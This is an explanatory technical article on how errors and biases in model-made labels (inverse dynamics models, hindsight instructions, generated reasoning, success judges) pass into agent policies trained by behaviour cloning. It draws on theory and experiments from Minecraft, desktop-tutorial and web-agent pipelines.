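# Training agents on trajectories labelled by other models: how errors and biases pass into new policies

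## What does it mean to train an agent on labels made by other models?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by taking a series of actions and receiving a new observation after each one. An observation may be a screenshot, a frame of a video game or an image from a robot's camera, and an action may be a mouse click, a key press or the closing of a gripper. The policy is the trained model that picks the next action, given the observation and an instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how roboticists long trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. Developers now more often aim for a generalist policy, one model that handles many tasks and sometimes many programs or robot bodies. They usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, and train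 it further to output actions. In robotics, the result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

Further training for an agent requires recordings of tasks with the right action for each step. Few such recordings exist, so developers use other models to supply the missing parts. An older agent performs the tasks, or a vision-language model describes existing recordings, and the new policy learns from the result. The other model's mistakes and peculiar habits then become part of the training data.

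### From a recording to a policy

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. In an example from *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), a user wants the media player VLC to go up to 200% of normal volume. The user opens the Tools menu, chooses Preferences, switches to the full list of settings, finds the maximum volume among the interface options, types 200 over the old value and clicks Save. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a trajectory as an instruction I followed by pairs of states and actions, (I, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where each state is a screenshot and the last action declares the task finished or failed.

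Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to turn trajectories into a policy. Training raises the probability of each recorded action, P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), given the instruction and the states and actions so far. A trajectory of N steps yields N training samples. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) uses the instruction, a text list of the earlier actions and the current screenshot as the input, and the next action as the target. One sample from the VLC recording would pair a screenshot of the settings list with the action "type 200". The training objective doesn't measure how loud VLC ends up, only how closely the policy matches the recorded actions, so the policy learns to reproduce any errors in them.

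Now suppose the only recording is a YouTube tutorial. It shows the screen changing, but it has no log of clicks and keys, and no request in the words a user would type to an agent. The reason for switching to the full settings list is also missing, unless the narrator explains it. The video has no label showing whether the task succeeded, and the presenter may have forgotten to click Save. A model can supply all four missing pieces of information.

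### The four labels

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) usually labels the actions, inferring what the user did from the screen before and after. It typically errs by missing or misnaming actions that leave little visible trace. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of a "K" appearing in a text box, which almost certainly means somebody pressed the K key. It also gives the harder example of a copy command, which is difficult to detect until the pasted text appears later, so a labeller that works from two neighbouring frames has little evidence of it. The other common source of actions is an older agent that performs the task itself. Its clicks are logged exactly, so the concern is poor choices rather than wrong records.

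The instruction usually comes from a VLM that receives the finished recording and writes a request to fit it, a practice known as hindsight labelling. The typical error is an instruction that is too vague or that names an outcome the recording does not contain. Song and colleagues use a simpler label, the video's title. A title such as "make VLC louder" would fit a recording that ends at 150% as well as one that ends at 200%, so the wording would give a policy trained on both no basis for preferring either volume.

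Reasoning is the short text before each action that explains what is on the screen and what to do next. A VLM writes this too, and the typical error is a plausible explanation that does not match the screen or the real reason for the action. Wang and colleagues recorded people working on their own computers to build AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 desktop tasks. They found that a policy trained directly on the screenshots and actions completed only 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for every step. Claude was given the action the person had taken, with a red marker on the spot where the mouse went, so it was explaining a known action rather than working out what to do.

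The last label is a verdict on whether the attempt worked. It comes from a success judge, normally a language model or VLM that receives the task and some record of the attempt. The judge's most damaging error is the false positive, in which it marks a failed trajectory as successful. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a pipeline for generating desktop trajectories, people re-checked 100 trajectories that the automatic judge had passed and disagreed with it on 13, mostly borderline cases. The sample contained only accepted trajectories, so it can't be used to estimate how often the judge rejected good attempts.

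Few datasets have purely human or purely machine labels. AgentNet counts as human-annotated, and people performed all its tasks, but Claude rewrote vague task goals and flagged steps as wrong or redundant. Training then skipped the flagged steps.

### Why developers use model labels

The usual argument for training on model-made labels is that they cost less than human ones. Song and colleagues report that hand-labelling 22,000 tasks for AgentNet took six months and over $32,000, about $1.45 a task, while the web already holds an enormous stock of tutorials and screencasts. But according to the primary source, Wang and colleagues spent only about $20,000 on human annotation and the rest of the roughly $32,000 on reasoning written by Claude, at about $0.60 a task. The human work therefore cost less than a dollar a task, which is no more than the machine alternative in *Fara-7B* (2025), where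 generating and checking each of 145,000 trajectories with premium models cost roughly $1.

AgentNet was cheap because its part-time annotators completed about ten tasks an hour. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that several other human-curated datasets cost $4 to $425 a task, partly because the assumed wage ranges from $2 to $25 an hour. Its own synthetic trajectories cost about $0.60 each. Labelling trajectories step by step is the most expensive work. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) spent 5 to 20 hours on each task labelling every step of model-produced trajectories.

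The better reason to use labels made by models is volume. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of expert demonstrations with detailed action logs, has 55 hours of human desktop recordings. Standard Intelligence has a corpus of 11 million hours of screen recordings. Contractors labelled 40,000 hours, and the company trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on those and used it to label the corpus. This gives about 275 hours of machine-labelled video for each hour with human labels.

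Robotics has reached a similar point. Kadam and Parsa put the training data of π₀, a prominent VLA from 2024, at about 10,000 hours. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi Robotics (2026) trained on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people recorded with handheld grippers. A VLM captioned the recordings segment by segment in roughly two weeks. A person watching the footage once, for forty hours a week, would need about fifty years. At that scale, the alternative to a model's labels is no labels, so the price per task hardly matters.

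### Random and systematic error, annotation error and inherited bias

How much harm a bad label does depends partly on the pattern it belongs to. Random errors scatter independently across examples. Systematic errors recur in the same situations, so a policy can learn them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a formula for the difference, which they developed for human annotators. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

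Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is the error caused by the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary slip from tiredness or distraction. β and ρ are systematic, while σ is random. In a large crowd, annotators' tendencies differ and partly cancel out. A developer who labels a whole dataset with one model gets the same ρ in every label, and querying that model again averages out only σ.

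Why random error is the milder kind can be shown in a line of algebra. Take labels with two values and flip each one independently with probability η, below one half. A model whose true error rate is R will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)R

With η at 20%, a model that errs 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that errs 10% of the time disagrees with 26%, so the more accurate model still has the lower disagreement rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that learning from such labels is possible because this ordering is preserved, although the amount of data needed depends on the noise rate.

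Systematic label errors can make training favour a wrong policy over a correct one. Suppose an action labeller records every double click as a single click, and double clicks make up 5% of the steps in the dataset. A policy that acts correctly will match only 95% of the labels, while one that has learned the labeller's mistake will match all of them, so training favours the mistaken policy. More data from the same labeller will only reinforce the error.

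Random label errors can also reduce performance. *PAVE* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies, tests this by randomly flipping labels that a learned critic had assigned to recorded attempts. The success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a simulation benchmark with altered scenes, fell from 87.0% to 83.8% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 82.7% with 20% flipped. The paper cautions that random flipping does not measure the separate risk of systematic errors in rare situations, such as a robot recovering from a slip.

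*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes three kinds of label noise distinguished in the literature. Noise can be completely random, depend on the true label (for example, if scrolls are mislabelled more often than clicks), or depend on the particular example. Model labellers probably produce all three at once, and their errors on hard examples are likely the most difficult to correct.

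A second distinction is between annotation errors and inherited biases. An annotation error is a label that misdescribes the recording, as when an IDM outputs "type 20" where the VLC user typed 200. An inherited bias is a teacher's habit that the student learns from accurate labels. The teacher is the model whose outputs serve as training data, and the student is the model that learns from them. For example, if an older agent performing the task always closes the settings and reopens them to check before saving anything, the log of this detour is accurate, and a policy trained on it will make the detour too.

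*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its pipeline for web agents. Agents often succeed despite redundant clicks, needless page visits and repeated checks, and a student that imitates them ends up "correct but slow".

Comparing a label with the recording reveals an annotation error but not an inherited bias, because a biased action can be labelled accurately. To find the bias, someone must first decide how the task should be done. Inherited biases are also systematic almost by definition, whereas annotation errors may or may not be. Human demonstrators have habits too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the quickest methods, such as keyboard shortcuts. But AgentNet drew on more than 600 people with varying habits, while a dataset from one teacher model reflects that model's habits throughout.

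When a success judge marks a failed attempt as successful, that false positive is an annotation error, and the trajectory it adds to the training set is an accurate record of the failed attempt.

### The route from labeller to filter to new policy

The Fara-1.5 pipeline uses other models to produce and filter its training data. A language model proposes a task for a website, and GPT-5.4, the teacher, attempts it, producing a short thought and an action at each step. Three model-based judges then filter the trajectories. On live websites, the first scores the trajectory against a list of criteria for the task and requires at least 0.8; the second rates efficiency from 1 to 5 and requires at least 4; the third checks that the agent paused for the user's consent before any irreversible step. Only trajectories that pass all three are used to train the students, which are versions of the open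 model Qwen3.5 in three sizes. The students learn by supervised training to reproduce the teacher's thoughts and actions.

Errors can enter at each stage. The proposed task may be unclear or impossible, so another model screens the proposals. The teacher may misread a page, or succeed in a roundabout way. The judge that filters the attempts can pass a failure or discard a success, and Awadallah and colleagues note that language models used as judges may hallucinate. On the synthetic websites they built, they can compare the site's database before and after the attempt, and they report less label noise there than from the judge they use on live sites. Even a perfect judge would change the data, because it would remove tasks that the teacher cannot do, and the student would never see an example of them. Any habit of the teacher that no judge tests for also stays in the training data.

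In the last stage, training, a student may fail to reproduce what a stronger teacher did. Awadallah and colleagues blocked GPT-5.4 from jumping ahead with complex web addresses, partly because this is hard for smaller models to learn. Their largest student completes 72.3% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, against 83.4% for the teacher, which they treat as an approximate ceiling for this kind of training. The training objective doesn't account for where a step came from or whether it was needed, so the student is trained to imitate an unnecessary click that the efficiency judge missed just as much as the click that completes the task.

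## How does a labelling error become an error of the new policy?

When the labels for one situation differ, behaviour cloning trains the policy to give each action a probability that reflects how often it appeared as the label. Some of the labeller's errors disappear when the policy uses those probabilities to choose an action, but others remain. A single remaining error can spoil the rest of an attempt, because each action determines what the agent sees next.

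### When errors average out

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and a labeller gets 30% of its labels wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong actions. In a thousand recordings of the same screen, about 700 labels will be correct, and each wrong action will appear about 33 times. A well-trained policy learns these frequencies as probabilities. If it always takes the most likely action, it will be right every time on that screen. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it will be wrong 30% of the time, as often as the labeller.

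In theory the error rate can go much higher. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with K classes and unlimited data, evenly spread noise does no lasting harm as long as its probability stays below (K − 1)/K. For ten actions the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label is no more common than any single wrong one. In the image-classification experiments of *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), skewing the errors towards particular wrong classes also made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. The margin between the right label and the most common wrong one therefore matters more than the overall error rate.

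Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on chess moves, including real mistakes, by human players whose ratings stayed below a cap. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. They prove that a model sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, can't outperform the best of its teachers if each teacher is equally likely to label any given position. At a temperature near zero, the model effectively takes a majority vote among its teachers. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

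The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of diversity, since the moves in that dataset varied less from player to player. A dataset labelled by one model may have the same problem, because its only variety comes from the model's own randomness.

Averaging also needs enough similar examples. Most chess positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, and two desktop screenshots are rarely identical, so a policy has to pool labels across situations that are only similar. This pooling is imperfect when data is limited, which may partly explain why random label flips still lowered the robot policy's score in *PAVE* by several points. *PAVE* also notes that a network's shared parameters can spread mislabelled behaviour.

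### When more data makes the error worse

Suppose the labeller confuses two buttons in one dialog box and names the wrong one 60% of the time. With 11 examples of the dialog, the wrong button has a 75% chance of being the majority label, and with 101 examples the chance is 98%. Always taking the most likely action removed the scattered errors, but here it makes the policy repeat the majority error. If the wrong button is the majority label, the policy will press it every time, although the labeller was wrong in only 60% of cases.

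Average accuracy can hide this. If the dialog makes up 1% of all steps and the labeller is perfect everywhere else, its overall accuracy is 99.4%. The labeller in the ten-action example was only 70% accurate, yet a policy trained on enough of its labels would handle the dialog correctly.

### A bound for labels from an inverse dynamics model

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) states exactly how much labelling error can reach the policy when actions are inferred from video. It considers the same arrangement as Standard Intelligence's, in which an IDM trained on a small labelled set supplies the actions for a much larger collection of video, and a policy learns from the result.

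Write ĥ(a | s, s′) for the probability that the IDM gives to action a when it sees the state s before the action and the state s′ after it. The true inverse dynamics, h\*(a | s, s′), is the real probability that the expert took that action, given the same two states. The policy faces a harder problem, because it must act before s′ exists. What it learns from the labels is therefore the IDM's answer averaged over the next states that follow s in the videos:

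π̂(a | s) = Σ ĥ(a | s, s′) · v\*(s′ | s), summed over s′

Here v\*(s′ | s) is how often s′ comes after s when the expert is acting. To compare π̂ with the expert policy π\*, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution q stands in for another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when q gives little probability to something that p does often. The result is

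average over s of D(π\* ‖ π̂) ≤ average over (s, s′) of D(h\* ‖ ĥ)

In words, the new policy is on average no further from the expert than the labeller is from the true inverse dynamics.

The proof compares two ways of generating an action together with a next state. One is the expert's real behaviour, and the other takes the next state from the videos and the action from the labeller. Both have the same distribution of next states, so all the divergence between them comes from the labeller's errors. This total also equals the divergence over actions alone, which is the policy's, plus the divergence that remains over next states once the action is known. That remainder can't be negative, so the policy's divergence is at most the labeller's.

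The remainder consists of labelling errors that cancel out. Suppose that at some point in a document the expert turns the mouse wheel half the time and presses Page Down the other half, and that the labeller gives 80% to the true action and 20% to the other. The labeller's divergence is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, but its two mistakes offset each other, so the policy learns a fifty-fifty split and matches the expert exactly. If the expert always presses Page Down there, and the screen always responds in the same way, nothing offsets the error and the policy inherits the full 0.22. The policy would still press Page Down if it took its likeliest action, since the bound applies to the learned probabilities and not to how an action is chosen from them.

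The bound is useful because the labeller's task is often easier to learn than the policy's. In a maze, a policy has to learn the route, but a labeller only has to infer the direction of each move from the change in position. Morin and colleagues show that a linear classifier is enough for this. In nine of 16 simple video games, training on IDM labels greatly outperformed cloning the small labelled set alone. In the other seven, the gains were modest or absent. The advantage tended to be larger in games where the character moved only in response to the player, without momentum, gravity or moving platforms. The accuracy of such labellers on real screens and robots has to be measured.

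The bound relies on strong assumptions. The supply of unlabelled video must be unlimited, the policy network must be able to represent the averaged labels, and training must find the best fit. The videos must also show the expert doing the task, but Morin and colleagues acknowledge that realistic video would often come from another environment or another demonstrator. A policy trained on a clumsy presenter's tutorials will approach that presenter's behaviour. The bound also becomes useless if the labeller gives zero probability to an action that the expert took, because the divergence is then infinite. This happens whenever a pipeline keeps only the labeller's best guess and that guess is wrong.

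The most important limitation for agents is that both averages are taken over states the expert visits, so the inequality does not apply to the policy's behaviour in other states.

### How errors grow over an episode

Even small error rates matter in long tasks. If a policy is right on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 97% per step, the figure is 22%.

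The assumption that errors are independent suits random errors better than systematic ones. An error rate of 1% per step could come from a single dialog that the policy misunderstands, if it appears five times in each of a tenth of all 50-step tasks. Nine tasks in ten would then be free of error. The remaining tenth would go wrong on every attempt, so retrying them wouldn't help, whereas it often does when errors are independent.

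The arithmetic so far counts only whether an error occurs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the consequences of an error can be worse than the error itself. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the test examples resemble the training examples, but a policy's actions influence which states it encounters next. One wrong click may open a window that appears in none of the recordings. Because the policy was not trained on that window, it is more likely to err again and move even further from the states in its training data.

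If the policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, and the task lasts H steps, the expected loss can grow in proportion to εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that never recovers loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With ε at 1% and H at 50, summing over t gives an expected loss of about 11 steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected loss would be half a step. Doubling the task to 100 steps raises the expected loss to about 37 steps, more than three times as much.

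For more than a decade, researchers took this quadratic growth as the main argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is avoidable under certain conditions. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the loss in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

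8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that an episode can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The length of the task doesn't appear. For a task that simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 whether it takes ten steps or a thousand. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with H and so does the loss, but linearly.

The argument considers whole trajectories. Until the policy first departs from the expert, both pass through the same states, so the probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The analysis therefore needs no additional penalty for unfamiliar states. Longer tasks still fail more often at a fixed accuracy per step, which is consistent with the 60% and 22% figures. The result implies that longer demonstrations improve accuracy per step when the network uses the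 same parameters at every step, because each demonstration supplies more examples for training them. With separate parameters for each step, the extra factor of H returns. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not increase with the length of the task.

These guarantees assume that the recorded actions are the expert's own. If the labels are wrong, the policy approaches a corrupted version of the expert, and the horizon can matter again. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse a teacher that follows a good policy most of the time but takes a stray action with probability η at each step. They ask how many of its trajectories a student needs in order to match the clean policy underneath. Their guarantee for cloning includes the factor

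1 / (1 − η)ᴴ⁺²

For a 50-step task, this is about 1.7 when η is 1%, 240 when it is 10%, and over 100 million when it is 30%. They also prove that in the worst case, no method that uses only the recordings can avoid exponential growth, even if the noise is known exactly.

This case differs from the one in the averaging argument, where 30% random error was harmless, because this teacher carries out its mistakes. Its random mistakes can therefore do more damage than equally frequent ones by an annotator. When an IDM mislabels a video, the recording still shows the expert's route, and correct labels from similar moments can outweigh the wrong one. When an older agent takes a wrong action, the rest of the recording follows from it. A teacher that errs on 10% of its steps completes 50 steps without a mistake about once in 190 attempts, so very few recordings show the later stages of the task as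 a competent agent would reach them.

### Continuous actions

The results for discrete actions don't carry over well to robots, whose actions are usually continuous numbers, such as the distance to move an arm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the earlier bounds count how often the policy and the expert agree exactly. A policy can agree exactly with the expert on which button to press, but when it outputs a distance, it may be extremely close to the expert's and still almost never match it.

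Control problems can be constructed in which small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet the student's error during execution can still exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows like 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. 1.05ᴴ is about 11 after 50 steps and 17,000 after 200. The error grows because the training data don't fully determine how the system responds to the student's actions. Two different systems can fit the data equally well, and corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other.

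The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with no randomness or with randomness that is the same in every state. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, accumulated less error. Action chunking, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before it looks again, reduced the error further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

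These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show that robot policies usually fail this way. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its losses didn't grow with the length of the task. But since such failures are possible, a small but consistent offset in a robot's action labels can't be dismissed merely because it is small.

### When recovery breaks the compounding

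The quadratic bound assumes that a policy never recovers from an error. Some errors, such as submitting the wrong order, may be impossible to undo, but many are less serious. An agent that opens the wrong menu, for example, can press Escape. If each error loses three steps and the policy then recovers, the expected loss in the 50-step example falls from 11 steps to 1.5, and it grows only linearly with the length of the task.

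Foster and colleagues formalise this idea as the recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is low, recovery is possible, but the policy still has to learn how to recover, and recordings of flawless performances contain no recoveries to learn from. Pipelines that select for efficiency probably make this worse, since a trajectory with a mistake and a correction looks less efficient than one with neither.

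One remedy is to let the student act during training and have the expert supply the right action in the states the student reaches. Ross and Bagnell proposed two early methods that do this while gradually handing control from the expert to the learned policy, and reported improved performance in a racing game and in Mario Bros. Sriraman and colleagues prove that when the teacher is noisy, querying it on the student's own states reduces the exponential growth to polynomial growth, because a stray wrong answer no longer determines which state is recorded next.

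One experiment used a small language model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out its intermediate steps. At each step, the teacher had a 20% chance of producing a random token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. A student that cloned the teacher's outputs learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Another student reached perfect accuracy by writing its own solutions, always choosing its most likely token, and learning from the teacher's response at each step. Existing methods that also queried the teacher but sampled the student's solutions at random failed, so querying alone was not enough.

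Another remedy is to disturb the expert during recording so that the data include corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends also including undisturbed recordings, because a policy that fits the disturbed ones perfectly can still drift from the expert's normal path. The amount of drift depends on the size of the disturbances.

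All of these remedies depend on good labels in states that competent demonstrations rarely contain. A labeller trained mainly on such demonstrations has had few examples of those states to learn from. The systematic errors that *PAVE* warns about in rare recovery states therefore matter more than those states' small share of the data would suggest.

### Is label noise harmless in practice?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined research suggesting that bad labels hardly matter in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and training reinforces those that match a stored answer. One earlier study had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers scored within 5% of one trained on clean data when tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics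 problems. Another had found large improvements even with up to 40% of the rewards randomly flipped.

In a sample of 20 supposedly incorrect answers, Zhu and Kang found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had missed an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge, and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers. It scored 8.5% to 10% lower than the same model trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Training on random integers as answers made the model worse than it was before training.

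They found a similar effect with natural human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Light noise did much less damage than heavy noise. Performance in mathematics fell by about 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8% when all of them were. At 50% noise, none of the five modified training algorithms tested fully recovered the lost performance, including one that was given the true noise rate.

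Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the difference between random and systematic error. Repeated attempts at a problem can average out randomly flipped rewards, because the flips vary from one attempt to the next, but a wrong stored answer produces the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang argue that systematic error is the realistic kind, because the software that compares answers normally follows deterministic rules.

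The source of the wrong answers also mattered. They came from the base model's own failed attempts, so the model already tended to make these mistakes, and training strengthened the tendency. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on them than on clean data. Developers who let an agent label its own attempts risk strengthening its mistakes in the same way.

The experiments don't show how large these losses would be for agents trained by behaviour cloning. They covered mathematics and database queries, where a final answer can be checked, and they used RLVR, in which a wrong label can only reinforce an answer that the model already produces. In behaviour cloning, a wrong label can teach the policy an action that it would never have tried.

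## How accurate are actions inferred from video, and does the accuracy matter?

In theory, a policy trained on actions inferred by an inverse dynamics model (IDM) ends up, on average, no further from the expert than the IDM is. This doesn't establish how accurate IDMs are on real video, or how much their accuracy affects what the finished agent can do. The most direct evidence comes from desktop software, where one team trained the same agents on the same videos with two different sets of labels. Training on inferred actions first worked at scale in a video game.

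### Learning to label Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools. They hired contractors to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second, and trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. A classifier removed segments with overlays, such as the player's face, and segments from other modes of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the IDM to label the remaining video with actions, then trained a policy on it by behaviour cloning.

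On contractor recordings it had not been trained on, the IDM predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. Its task was easier than the policy's because it could use the whole clip, including the frames after each action. If the view swings left, the IDM can infer that the player moved the mouse left without having to infer why. In a direct comparison, the IDM needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

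The size of this advantage is a little surprising, because a model with more inputs normally needs more data. Morin and colleagues explain it partly by the simpler rule the labeller has to learn, as in the maze example, and partly by randomness. Suppose players at a fork in a cave go left or right for no visible reason. A policy needs many examples to estimate how often they go each way, while a labeller is given the next frame, which shows which way the player went. The same reasoning implies that the labeller loses its advantage when different actions lead to the same next frame.

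Baker and colleagues also tested how good the IDM has to be. They trained IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor data, used each one to label the same videos of the early game, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the IDM had learned from less than 10 hours of data, the policy crafted nothing. Policies made crafting tables, which players need for most other tools, only when the IDM had learned from at least 50 hours. Beyond 100 hours, about 5% of the contractor data, the policies improved little or not at all. But the test used fewer videos than the main run, and a task that needs more precise actions might have exposed errors that the crafting counts missed.

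Many of the remaining errors seem to have averaged out. To collect a log, a player holds the attack button for three seconds, or 60 consecutive actions. If each label had an independent 9.4% chance of being wrong, only about one in 370 such sequences would be free of errors, yet the policy learned to chop down trees. It was much worse at making crafting tables, a task that requires dragging items to particular slots in a menu. It made 0.19 an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Label errors may have contributed, but the players in web videos may also have behaved differently from the contractors.

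### The same videos with two sets of labels

Desktop tutorials need more exact labels, because a click has to land on the right control and typed text has to match. Song and colleagues trained their IDM without human labelling. A script opened pages from a public web archive and took random actions on them, such as clicking, scrolling and typing common English words. In three and a half days it recorded about 600,000 actions, with screenshots from before and after each one. The IDM receives the two screenshots and chooses among six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait and move, adding a position or text where the action requires it.

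They labelled 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications with this IDM, and then again with TongUI, an existing pipeline that prompts a computer-use agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to name each action. On a test set with 100 examples of each type of action, the IDM got both the action and its details right 91.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for TongUI. TongUI named the right type of action in 84.3% of cases, so about 43% of its errors were only in the details, such as where to click.

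The difference grows over a whole tutorial. For one tutorial, on resizing an image in GIMP, the IDM produced 17 actions. If errors were independent and as frequent as in the test, the IDM would label about 23% of tutorials of that length without a mistake, and TongUI about 0.4%.

Song and colleagues trained two students on each set of labels: UI-TARS-1.5-7B itself (a specialised computer-use agent) and Qwen 2.5-VL 7B (a general VLM with little ability to operate a computer). They tested both on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. They also tested UI-TARS on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks.

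| Student and benchmark | Before training | With TongUI labels | With IDM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |

The videos were the same, so the large gap between the last two columns in every row comes from the labels. UI-TARS performed better with no further training than after training on the TongUI labels.

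The results have no error bars, and some of the changes are small. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks, so the gain of 3.8 points for UI-TARS is about 14 tasks and the loss of 3.5 points is about 13. If the tasks are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.3 points, so neither change is convincing alone. The 7.3-point gap between the two trained versions is more than twice the standard error, and the gap on WindowsAgentArena is wider and in the same direction. The totals for UI-TARS are slightly different in a breakdown by application, with 93 tasks solved before training (25.2%) and 104 after (28.2%).

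In another experiment, Qwen reached 3.3% after training on 10,000 of the IDM-labelled videos, 4.9% after 25,000 and 13.0% after all 53,125. With the weaker TongUI labels on all the videos it reached 5.4%, about the same as with IDM labels on roughly half of them.

The labels also made a difference when Song and colleagues, instead of training a model, put a few labelled tutorials into the prompts of larger models as worked examples. With IDM labels, OpenAI's o3 rose from 21.8% to 24.3% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5%. With TongUI labels, they fell to 21.1% and 43.4%. Each drop is only two or three tasks, so it may be chance, but the TongUI examples didn't help. The IDM examples also included reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the actions alone, o3 reached 23.0% and Claude 44.4%, and with only the video frames neither model improved.

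### Why the same labels helped one student and harmed another

Training on the TongUI labels raised Qwen's score and lowered that of UI-TARS. The simplest explanation is that the two models differed in how much they already knew. Qwen had almost no experience of operating a computer, so even labels with many errors could teach it the format of an action and that clicking a menu opens it. Its score, at 1.9%, could also hardly fall. UI-TARS had already learned these basics from better data, so the errors could do it more harm.

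UI-TARS was also training on its own labels, since TongUI's labels came from the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Correct labels would often have shown it things it could already do, and wrong ones would have reinforced mistakes it already tended to make, as in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment. But identifying an action in a recording is a different task from choosing one, so the labels may have contained some information that UI-TARS lacked when acting, though not enough to outweigh the errors.

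Song and colleagues suggest that the drop is larger on WindowsAgentArena because UI-TARS is weaker on Windows than on the Ubuntu desktops of OSWorld, so its labels for Windows videos are probably worse too. This is plausible, but they did not measure label accuracy separately for the two systems. The scores that show UI-TARS to be weaker on Windows also come from different tasks with different limits, 15 steps on WindowsAgentArena and 50 on OSWorld-Verified.

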